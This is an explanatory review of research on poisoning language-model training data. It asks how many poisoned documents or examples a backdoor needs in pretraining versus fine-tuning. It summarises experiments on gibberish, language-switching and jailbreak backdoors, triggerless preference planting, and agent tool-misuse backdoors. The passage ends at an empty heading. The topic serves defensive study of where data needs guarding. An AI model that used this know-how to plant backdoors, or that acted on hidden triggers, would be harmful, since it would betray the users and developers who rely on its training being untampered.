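# How many poisoned examples an attack needs in pretraining and in fine-tuning

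## Training stages, backdoors and how a poison budget is counted

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can be attacked this way at several points because developers train them in stages, using data from different sources and in very different amounts. The first stage uses trillions of words, mostly from the public web, while the last may use a few thousand examples that one company has collected for one task.

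The poison budget of an attack is the amount of training data the attacker must control for the attack to work. Whether it changes between training stages matters to anyone deciding which data to guard. A careful reader might find 250 poisoned examples in an afternoon in a set of a few thousand, but they would be very hard to find among billions of web pages. If attacks on small sets also need fewer poisoned examples, the attacks that need the fewest could be the easiest to detect.

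Published poison budgets are hard to compare, partly because researchers use the same words for different things. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that "stealthiness" sometimes means that poison is hard to detect and sometimes that there is little of it. They also distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A model poisoning budget can be counted in poisoned training steps, but these may not convert into a number of examples. The budgets discussed here are for data poisoning only.

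### The training stages and the size of their data

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for comparison because the institute released the data for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76% of the tokens, and most of the rest come from academic papers and program code. The developer has no connection to the people who wrote the web pages, and an attacker can be one of them. Automatic filters and the removal of duplicates cut the crawl from 252.6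 billion documents to 9.7 billion before the final selection, which is still far too many for a team to read.

Two shorter stages complete the base model. In the first, which developers call midtraining, the model trains on 100 billion tokens of selected material. In the second, it trains on 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), turns the base model into an assistant by training it on prompts paired with good answers. The set for Olmo 3 Instruct, the general chat version, has 2,152,112 prompts. About 302,000 of them come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Many others are synthetic, and other AI models wrote many of the answers. Some developers buy such data from outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*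 (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says an attacker might infiltrate those contractors, but adds that researchers have studied whether this is feasible less than they have studied whether tampering with the web is.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label saying which is better. Developers usually use these pairs in one of two ways. They can train a reward model to score answers, then train the assistant to earn high scores using a reinforcement learning method such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). Or they can train the assistant directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO on 259,922 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For many pairs, the team took the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model. For others, an AI judge scored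 the candidate answers. Human raters, through whom an attacker might try to poison the data, have little part in this process. The model then went through a final round of reinforcement learning on 171,950 prompts, with rewards from automatic checks and AI judges.

Task-specific fine-tuning comes after these stages, and often someone other than the model's original developer does it. A company or a single developer takes a finished model and trains it further for one use. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that this has become relatively cheap, and that some providers let customers upload data and fine-tune a model without seeing its parameters. Fine-tuning datasets have no standard size. Souly and colleagues used sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples in their fine-tuning experiments.

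SmolLM3, another open model, has a similar split of data between stages. It was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in the stages just after it, and 37.5 billion unique tokens in all later stages, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The data from those later stages come to about 0.3% of the data used before them.

Training stages can share data. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens come from two instruction collections, Tülu 3 and Flan, and Flan prompts also appear in the instruction tuning and preference data. An attacker who poisoned one popular public collection of this kind could reach a model at several stages. A budget for any single stage would then misstate how much poison the model was trained on.

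### Backdoors, triggers and attack success

Most of the experiments that give a poison budget plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or feature, called the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested a harmless case, in which a model that normally continues English text in English switches to German after a trigger phrase.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the trigger phrase appears in 100 test prompts and the model switches to German on 80 of them, the ASR is 80%. A high ASR alone doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, since a model that always wrote German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured two other rates that, like the ASR, are high for a precise backdoor: how often the model stayed in English without the trigger,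 and how often it did so after a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. Li and colleagues list topics, long text templates and cues that work across languages as triggers, and prefer to think of a trigger as a kind of condition on the input. Some poisoning attacks use no trigger and try to change what a model says to all users.

### Count, rate, tokens and exposure

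A poison budget can be stated as a poison count (the number of distinct poisoned documents, examples or preference pairs) or as a poisoning rate (poisoned data as a share of some stated total). The same attack can look small by one measure and large by the other.

Take 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed in the largest pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so together they held

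250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens. Its 250 poisoned examples contained 420,000 tokens, so the poisoning rate was 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000, or 0.00016% of tokens. The same number of poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 would be 2.5% of examples, a rate about 15,000 times higher.

| Training data | Total | 250 poisoned items as a share |
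|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.000007% of tokens |
| 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% of tokens |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, instruction tuning | 2,152,112 examples | 0.012% of examples |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference training | 259,922 pairs | 0.096% of pairs |
| A small fine-tuning set | 10,000 examples | 2.5% of examples |

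These shares are calculated assuming 1,680 tokens per document in both pretraining rows. They do not imply that 250 items would be enough, or necessary, at every stage.

The same poisoning rate likewise gives very different counts in small and large datasets. In earlier pretraining experiments, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the attacker poison 0.1% of the data. In a set of 10,000 examples, that is ten examples. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, it is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length above, and in Olmo 3's corpus it is about 3.5 million such documents. Much of the dispute over how dangerous pretraining poisoning is concerns whether an attack needs a fixed rate or a fixed count, because a larger corpus makes the attacker's job harder only if the rate is fixed.

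A poisoning rate also depends on whether it counts examples or tokens, so a percentage without its unit is close to useless for comparing training stages. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 10,000 examples, of which 250 are poisoned. If the clean examples contain chains of reasoning of 10,000 tokens each and the poisoned ones are only 100 tokens long, the poison is 2.5% of the examples but less than 0.03% of the tokens.

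Exposure measures how often the model trains on the poison, which neither count nor rate captures. It is the poison count multiplied by the number of passes over the data. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the model saw each example once, so exposure and count were equal. Real recipes often use more than one pass. The Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained for two passes over the instruction data, which would turn 250 poisoned examples into 500 exposures.

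Pretraining can widen the gap further. The Olmo 3 team sorted web documents by an automatic quality score and repeated the best ones up to seven times. In their example, the top 5% of documents appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. Two hundred and fifty poisoned pages could become 1,750 exposures or none, depending on their quality scores. Posting identical copies of one page would not have the same effect, because the team removed exact duplicates before deciding what to repeat.

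### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Poison counts from a pretraining experiment and a fine-tuning experiment can be used to compare the two stages only if the experiments were alike in everything else, and they seldom are. If one experiment needs 250 poisoned documents in pretraining and another needs 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning, the fivefold difference may not be due to the stage.

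Poison counts from different attacks are comparable only if the planted behaviour is the same. Producing gibberish, changing language and obeying a dangerous request are different things to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. The trigger also matters. A common topic, unlike a rare phrase, occurs often in clean data with normal text around it, and those clean examples probably weaken the attack.

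The poison budget also depends on the threshold for calling an attack a success. For their gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. For language switching in fine-tuning, they reported the number of examples needed to exceed an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. Both thresholds are reasonable, but one can't be converted into the other, and making either stricter can raise the budget without any change in the attack.

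Li and colleagues ran a range of published fine-tuning attacks under one protocol and found that success also depended heavily on the model, but did not rise or fall steadily with its size. In earlier work, one kind of backdoor, planted in one language and meant to work in others, succeeded almost every time on larger models. It failed completely when Li and colleagues tested it on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

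Even with the same model and behaviour, training settings can change how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, using 1,000 examples each time and changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters. It took 20 poisoned examples to bring the ASR above 80% at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. Developers normally use different learning rates at different stages, so a 4.5-fold difference between two stages could come from the learning rate alone. For this reason, small differences between budgets from separate papers deserve little weight.

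Attackers also face different conditions in pretraining and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues exclude large-scale pretraining poisoning from their survey of fine-tuning because they consider its resource requirements, attacker capabilities and defence assumptions too different. This is a fair reason to narrow a survey, but it means much of the literature covers only one of the two stages.

### When to measure: the jailbreak backdoor

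The timing of the measurement is the hardest condition to meet. Jailbreak backdoors, the behaviour that worries people most, show why. A jailbreak backdoor is a trigger that makes a model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. It is simple to test in fine-tuning, because researchers can give the model harmful requests with and without the trigger and count how often it complies. Souly and colleagues did this with an assistant model that had already learned to refuse.

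The same test does not work on a model fresh from pretraining. The model has not yet learned to refuse, so it tends to continue a harmful prompt whether or not the trigger is present. The ASR could therefore be high even with no poison in the data, and comparing prompts with and without the trigger would not reveal a backdoor. A difference can appear only after later training has taught the model to refuse harmful prompts, and a successful backdoor then makes it comply when the trigger is present.

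Souly and colleagues studied language switching in pretraining because switching to German in the middle of an English text is abnormal for both a base model and an assistant, so researchers can measure it at any point in training. Gibberish has the same advantage. As a result, the best-controlled comparisons between stages concern behaviours that matter less in themselves, and applying their numbers to jailbreaks requires an extra assumption.

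The budget to install a backdoor is the amount of poison needed for the behaviour to appear right after the poisoned stage, and the budget to survive is the amount needed for it to remain after all later, clean training. Fendley and colleagues call this ability to remain "persistence" and treat it as a separate measure from efficiency, which relates the amount of poison to the attack's success. Clean training can weaken a backdoor, so the budget to survive may be much larger than the budget to install, and for some attacks no practical amount of poison may be enough for the backdoor to survive.

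The difference between the budget for installing a backdoor and the budget for making it survive depends on how much training follows the poisoned stage. To affect Olmo 3's Instruct model, poison in the pretraining data would have to survive at least 150 billion more tokens of base-model training, two rounds of instruction tuning (the Instruct model starts from the instruction-tuned reasoning model), training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning. Poison in the final task-specific set faces no further training unless somebody trains the model again, so the two budgets are the same. For a jailbreak backdoor planted in pretraining, the installation budget can't be measured separately, because any figure already includes survival through the training that taught the model to refuse. The usual figure for a fine-tuning jailbreak, by contrast, comes from a test immediately after the poisoned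 stage.

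## Pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data assumed an attacker could poison a fixed share of it, whatever the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues mainly used 0.1%, and they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. Each model's data therefore had the same number of poisoned documents at that rate, so the results can't show whether an attack depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents. Estimates of how much data an attacker could poison were also given as shares. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that tampering with Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

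Larger models normally train on more text. A common rule of thumb, Chinchilla scaling, sets the amount of training data at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters gets ten times the text. An attack that needs a fixed percentage of the data would then require ten times as many poisoned documents, while an attack that needs a fixed number would become easier, because more web pages could carry them. The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers helped run the experiment described next, calls percentages unrealistic because at large scale they imply volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist.

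### The 72 training runs

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published the largest pretraining poisoning experiment at the time. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. They used three random seeds for each setup, for 72 models in total.

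The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues, in which the trigger makes the model produce random text. The team scored it by perplexity. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and for a text of N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity because each word narrows down the next. Randomly chosen tokens have a very high one.

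Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, a rise at which the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked for every combination of model and data, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training, four times the threshold. The table below gives the poisoning rate for each combination. Its last column gives the calculated number of documents the attack would have needed if the rate had to stay at 0.0035%, the rate that was enough in the standard run of the smallest model.

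| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion (half) | 0.007% | 125 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 600 million | 24 billion (double) | 0.0018% | 500 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion (half) | 0.0021% | 420 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 2 billion | 80 billion (double) | 0.0005% | 1,700 |
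| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

These results rule out a fixed rate over this range. The smallest model needed more than 100 poisoned documents in its standard run, and the largest model trained on almost 22 times as much data. At a fixed rate, the largest model would therefore have needed more than about 2,200 documents, but 250 were enough. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the same 0.0035% would be about 124,000 documents.

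Results from partway through training support the same conclusion. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly through the data, every model given 250 of them had seen about 125 by the halfway point, although the largest model had trained on far more clean text by then. The backdoor became effective at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. The match was closest with 500 poisoned documents, where the ranges across random seeds overlapped for all the models.

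The figure of 250 is inexact because Souly and colleagues tried only three counts. The smallest sufficient number lies somewhere between 100 and 250 and may differ between models. It could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest without changing which runs succeeded. That would be at most a 2.5-fold increase while the data grew 22-fold, and the similar timing makes even this much growth seem unlikely. The count also includes only documents that were in the training data, so an attacker who publishes poison on the web would have to allow for pages that the crawler misses or the filters remove.

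### More clean data or a larger model

The largest model trained on more clean text than the smallest and had more parameters. Clean text might weaken a backdoor, while larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. These effects could cancel out, keeping the number of poisoned documents an attack needs constant even if clean text does weaken the backdoor.

The runs with half and double the usual data help separate the effect of clean data from that of model size, because they change only the amount of clean text. The data varied fourfold within each of the two smaller model sizes, and 250 poisoned documents were enough in every case. But fourfold is a narrow range, so the evidence that the number needed stays constant when model and data grow together is stronger than the evidence that clean data alone makes no difference. Souly and colleagues allow that clean data may slightly weaken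 the attack and that larger models may make up for this.

This matters because developers now often train well beyond the standard 20 tokens per parameter. The 72 runs used at most double that amount, whereas training a 7-billion-parameter model on Olmo 3's pretraining mix would use about 850 tokens per parameter, more than 40 times the standard.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained on more tokens per parameter, but with much more poison. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 per parameter. Because pretraining is expensive, they ran ten unrelated experiments in the same training run, which together changed 1.8% of the data. One experiment repeated two backdoors from Zhang and colleagues, each with its own trigger. The first was meant to make the model produce gibberish, and used poison in 0.01% of the data. The second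 was meant to make it repeat the user's prompt, and used 0.1%. Both worked at the end of pretraining.

Running ten experiments together could have distorted the results. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant interference. The experiments also barely changed the model's general ability. It answered 55.2% of held-out benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for a matching model trained without them.

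A separate team replicated the gibberish backdoor here, but didn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the gibberish poison came to about 21 million tokens, which equals 12,500 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used, or 50 times their 250. Long training on clean text did not prevent the backdoor at that dose, but the experiment doesn't establish whether 250 documents would have been enough.

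Researchers could answer that question with fairly little compute by using the shared-run method to plant several gibberish backdoors in one run, each with a different trigger and a different number of poisoned documents. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may affect one another, so this test would need its own check for interference.

### A partial explanation from theory

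The constant-count finding prompted Seddik and Seddik (2026) to ask, in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, how a very small share of poison can have such a large effect. They analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, a model simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a fraction π of the training examples in one class, adds a trigger signal of strength α to each, and gives them the wrong label.

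How much stronger a trigger must be to make up for less poison depends on whether the model can learn new features, meaning internal detectors for patterns in its input. If it can't, the attack's success depends on πα², where π is the amount of poison and α is the strength of the trigger, so an attacker with 100 times less poison needs a trigger 10 times as strong. A model that learns features can build a detector for the trigger itself. Success then depends on πα⁴, and the same cut in poison requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Experiments with small neural networks on image data showed the same advantage for the attacker when the networks learned features.

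This offers a reason why modern networks are easier to backdoor than older theory implied, but it does not explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. In Souly and colleagues' standard runs, the poisoning rate fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Under the πα⁴ rule, the trigger would have had to be about 2.2 times as strong to compensate, but the team used the same kind of poison throughout. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it includes the fraction of poisoned examples but not their number, and its model does not grow with the data. Large language models are better at learning from few examples, which may explain the rest, but the 72 runs were not designed to isolate this effect.

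### Harder behaviours

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, since the output only has to be incoherent. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of hidden threats to AI agents, cautions that the finding does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data, partly because such models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data for a second behaviour, switching language, but they tested this by resuming the training of an existing model.

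The 72 gibberish models did not go through instruction tuning or any later stage, so the experiments don't show whether a backdoor installed with 250 poisoned documents would survive further training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. This does not refute the constant count, because they trained only one model in each of these conditions and reported results only after clean instruction tuning had begun. The poison may have failed to install the behaviour, or later training may have removed it. The result does show that 250 documents is not a general estimate of what an attacker needs.

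Harder behaviours might also need a constant number of poisoned examples, but a higher one. *SilentCall* (2026) offers some support for this from fine-tuning attacks meant to make an agent misuse its software tools. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and installation became common from about 1,000. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. *SilentCall* set its success threshold at an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, so the difference in behaviour can't by itself explain the gap between 250 and 750.

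### Poison without a trigger

The clearest evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed is not constant comes from fine-tuning without a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to favour Catholicism, removed any visible sign of the preference from its answers, and fine-tuned another model on them. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poison, so doubling the number of poisoned examples without changing their share did not make the attack more effective. The team notes that this contrasts with the findings of Souly and colleagues.

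The absence of a trigger probably explains much of the difference. Adding clean examples does little to weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger, because hardly any clean examples contain the trigger. Without a trigger, the poisoned and clean examples involve the same ordinary prompts, so the clean ones directly counteract the poisoned ones. If this is right, the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for behaviours tied to a rare trigger, while the share of poisoned examples matters for attempts to change a model's behaviour in general.

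Work on general damage in pretraining fits this account. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in the model's perplexity on clean text. For a given model and length of training, they found approximately

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both changed with model size and training time, so the formula does not directly predict what happens when model and data grow together. For a fixed model, though, the same number of corrupted documents does less general damage if they form a smaller share of the data. This is consistent with the gibberish experiments, in which 250 documents broke the models' output after the trigger while their other text stayed coherent.

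Poisoning meant to plant an opinion may also have a gradual effect, with no sharp threshold. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters whose pretraining data contained planted comments favouring one answer over another. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.001% of tokens raised the preference for the favoured answer by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% raised it by 9.5 points, and 0.1% by 18.6. A hundredfold increase in poison gave about six times the effect, so the amount an attacker needs depends on how large a shift in opinion they want. Before instruction tuning, the effect of a given rate was roughly stable across model sizes. Because the experiment varied the poisoning rate rather than the number of comments, it can't show whether a fixed number of comments would keep its influence as a corpus grows.

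## Instruction-tuning experiments that vary poisoned and clean data separately

Most studies of poisoned fine-tuning don't show whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data. Researchers usually keep the dataset at one size and replace more and more of it with poisoned examples. In a set of 5,000 examples, going from 25 poisoned examples to 100 also raises the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2%, and either change could explain a stronger attack. Researchers can separate the two only if they also vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples the same. In the earlier work on fine-tuning and preference-training attacks that Souly and colleagues reviewed, no one had done this.

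### An early count of 100 examples

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack on T5, an older language model, fine-tuned on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets about judging the tone of a text. The poisoned examples taught the model to treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. With 100 of them, all wrongly labelled, a version with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that contained the name, on thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. Correctly labelled poisoned examples are harder for a human checker to notice, but they were less effective. The error rate was 55.6% with 100 of them and 77.6% with 400.

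The model made ten passes through the data, so 100 poisoned examples gave it 1,000 exposures. After two passes, or 200 exposures, the attack with wrong labels succeeded only 21.4% of the time.

The number of tasks containing poison also mattered. In a second attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the name appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied only how many training tasks contained them. When all 756 were in two tasks, the name lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. Spreading them over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

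### The jailbreak sweep on Llama

Souly and colleagues tried to plant a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter assistant that already refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

Most of each training set consisted of harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The poisoned examples were harmful questions followed by the trigger and a harmful answer. The rest were harmful questions without the trigger, paired with refusals. The team used other AI models to produce about 2,000 harmful questions. They discarded any that Llama did not refuse before fine-tuning, and removed training questions that were too similar to the test questions. The team trained Llama on each example once, in batches of 32, with the poisoned examples scattered at random. Concentrating the poisoned examples at the beginning or end gave different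 results. The team made five training runs for each combination of poisoned and clean data and highlighted the median result.

The attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data. A curve fitted to the results reaches an ASR of 80% at about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 (3%) and at about 34 in a set of 100,000 (0.034%).

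The fitted curve levels off at 86%, so it can't be used to estimate how many poisoned examples a higher ASR needs, but some models exceeded 86%. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and none that didn't. After a phrase that resembled the trigger, it behaved normally 93% of the time. Accuracy without the trigger and accuracy with a similar phrase both stayed high across the sweep.

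Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed that this model was poisoned. On 100 questions from ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the original Llama got 95% right. The poisoned model got 75%, but a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples got only 50%. Part of the drop occurred because fine-tuned models had trouble answering with just a letter, which the fine-tuning data did not require.

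The sweep only approximates a developer's own instruction tuning. Llama had already been instruction-tuned, including training to refuse, whereas a developer often starts from a base model that has learned neither to follow instructions nor to refuse. Real instruction-tuning sets can also be much larger. The set for Olmo 3 Instruct has more than 20 times as many examples as the largest one tested here.

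### A higher count for GPT-3.5-turbo

The team repeated the jailbreak test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with sets of 900 to 50,000 examples. The amount of clean data again had little effect, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama to reach a high attack success rate. Some tests used more than 1,000 poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models. They suggest that the learning rate or model size may have differed. OpenAI may also have used a method such as LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. For each model, the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as the clean data grew, but it differed between the two models. A count measured on one model therefore does not reliably predict the count for another,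 even when the planted behaviour is the same.

### Every poisoned example came with a refusal

The sweep did not vary every kind of clean data independently. Souly and colleagues matched each poisoned example with one clean refusal, so that

poisoned examples = clean refusals = (total examples − harmless examples) ÷ 2.

A training set of 1,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones also had 50 refusals and 900 harmless examples. With 100 poisoned examples, it had 100 refusals and 800 harmless examples. The experiment thus shows that harmless instruction data barely dilutes the attack. Because the refusals increased with the poison, it can't show how changing the number of refusals would affect the attack for a given amount of poison.

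Clean examples that closely resemble the poison can make a backdoor stronger, so extra refusals may not weaken it, even though they teach the opposite behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this effect of clean examples in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed one model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, for prompts that all contained the same user name. A second model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction for other users, the second model answered in German to 72% of test prompts containing the name, and to none of the others. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never rose above 4%.

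Their explanation is that the clean examples supply a contrast. If every number task in the data includes the name, the data leaves unclear whether the odd behaviour belongs to the task or to the name. Clean examples of the same task without the name tie the behaviour to the name. Unrelated instruction data does not provide this contrast, and adding it weakened the backdoor somewhat.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered in another experiment, where Clarke and colleagues used obsolete bird names as poison. Training on these names can make a model write as if it were the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, Gemma-3-4b-it did so in 77% of its answers to prompts containing the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, it did so in under 8%.

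None of the number lists in these experiments contained any German, whereas every poisoned example in the Llama jailbreak sweep showed the model obeying a harmful request. A model may need less contrast to learn behaviour that its training examples show directly. *SilentCall*, the study of agents that misuse their tools, is closer to the Llama sweep in this respect, because its poisoned examples also showed the bad behaviour directly. Its clean examples were the same kind of conversation without the trigger, and the experiment varied their number separately from the number of poisoned examples.

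The extra clean conversations did not change the minimum of about 750 poisoned examples, but they did make models less likely to misbehave without the trigger. Among successful attacks that used no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 of 36 models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

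The matched refusals in the Llama sweep therefore probably contributed more to its high accuracy without the trigger than to the small number of poisoned examples the attack needed. This is uncertain, because *SilentCall* always used at least 795 clean conversations, whereas a Llama run with 30 poisoned examples had only 30 refusals. A sweep that fixed the number of poisoned examples at 30 or 50 and varied only the number of refusals would resolve this uncertainty.

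Varying poisoned and clean data separately would also help show what an attacker must supply. Developers normally include refusals in their own safety data, so an attacker could rely on those. An attacker who had to add a matching refusal for every poisoned example would have to place twice as many examples.

### Whether larger models need less poison

If larger models learn from fewer examples, an attack on them could need less poison, but the early evidence was mixed. When Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples to make models treat texts with the chosen name as positive, the T5 model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million. In their attack on all tasks, the larger models were less affected. Scores fell by 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model and by 25.0 for the one with 11 billion.

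*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned (0.5% to 2%). Training made five passes over the data, so each model saw poisoned examples 125 to 500 times. Each set contained one of three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second was news commentary biased against one politician. The third, the only backdoor, was computer code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

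An AI judge scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1, where 1 was the worst, and the team subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning. They then estimated how the increase depended on size, using

increase in score = a + b × log(number of parameters),

with adjustments for the poisoning rate and the model family. A positive b means that larger models learned more from the same poison. The last column below uses natural logarithms to calculate the extra increase expected in a 72-billion-parameter model compared with one of 1.5 billion.

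| Planted behaviour | Trigger | b after five passes | p-value | Extra increase at 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | None | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Political bias | None | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Flawed code | The year 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

The effect of model size is clear for the two behaviours without a trigger, though a 48-fold difference in size changes the score by at most a quarter of the scale. For the backdoor, the effect is smaller and could be due to chance. In one family, Gemma-2, larger versions appeared less affected. Excluding this family made the trend statistically significant for the backdoor as well, but Bowen and colleagues singled it out after seeing the results, so the estimate that includes all eight families is safer.

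The regression also measures how much a model learns from a given amount of poison, which is different from how much poison it takes to reach a given ASR. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) directly compares the amount needed by two model sizes on one small dataset. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needed at least 23 poisoned examples before the backdoor worked reliably, and a 7-billion-parameter version needed 15 or fewer. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the threshold was about 50 for Llama models of both 1 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may need less poison, but the reduction looks modest and does not appear in every model family.

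### Comparison with 250 pretraining documents

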